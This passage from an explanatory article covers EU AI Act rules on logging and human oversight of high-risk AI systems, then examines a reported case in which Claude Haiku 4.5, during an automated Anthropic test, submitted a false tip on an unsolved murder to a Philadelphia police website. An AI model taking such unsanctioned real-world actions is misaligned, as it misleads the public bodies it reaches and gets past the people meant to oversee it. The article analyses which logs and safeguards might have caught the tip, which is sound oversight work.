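The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which are defined mainly by what they are used for. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered, while one that looks up train fares would not. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and both the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

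The Act also requires organisations to monitor these systems and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Suppliers must design the systems so that those people can stop them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the latest date is 2 August 2028.

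These rules make it more likely that a record will exist and that somebody will be responsible for it, but they set no deadline for reading any particular log. The six-month minimum for keeping logs can also be too short. Anthropic found the January incident in August, by which time a company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

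On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case, though it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to the police, so no detective had spent time on it.

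Anthropic found the case itself and reported it in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) as one of several kinds of behaviour seen in its own tests and internal work, including the submission of sensitive forms on real websites. The police had a record of the tip from the first day, but it gave them no reason to suspect that an AI had sent it, and only Anthropic could connect the form with the agent.

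An approval prompt would have helped only if someone had been there to answer it, which is unlikely in an automated test on random pages. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request would also have had little to compare them with, because the request was to make up tasks. A simpler rule, such as blocking every form submission to an outside website, would have stopped the tip without judging its content.

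The spam label limited the harm, and it did not depend on the agent's log. Reading the log later let Anthropic warn the police and change its training, but it was too late to recall the tip. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since taken the more drastic precaution of removing live web access from its internal tests.
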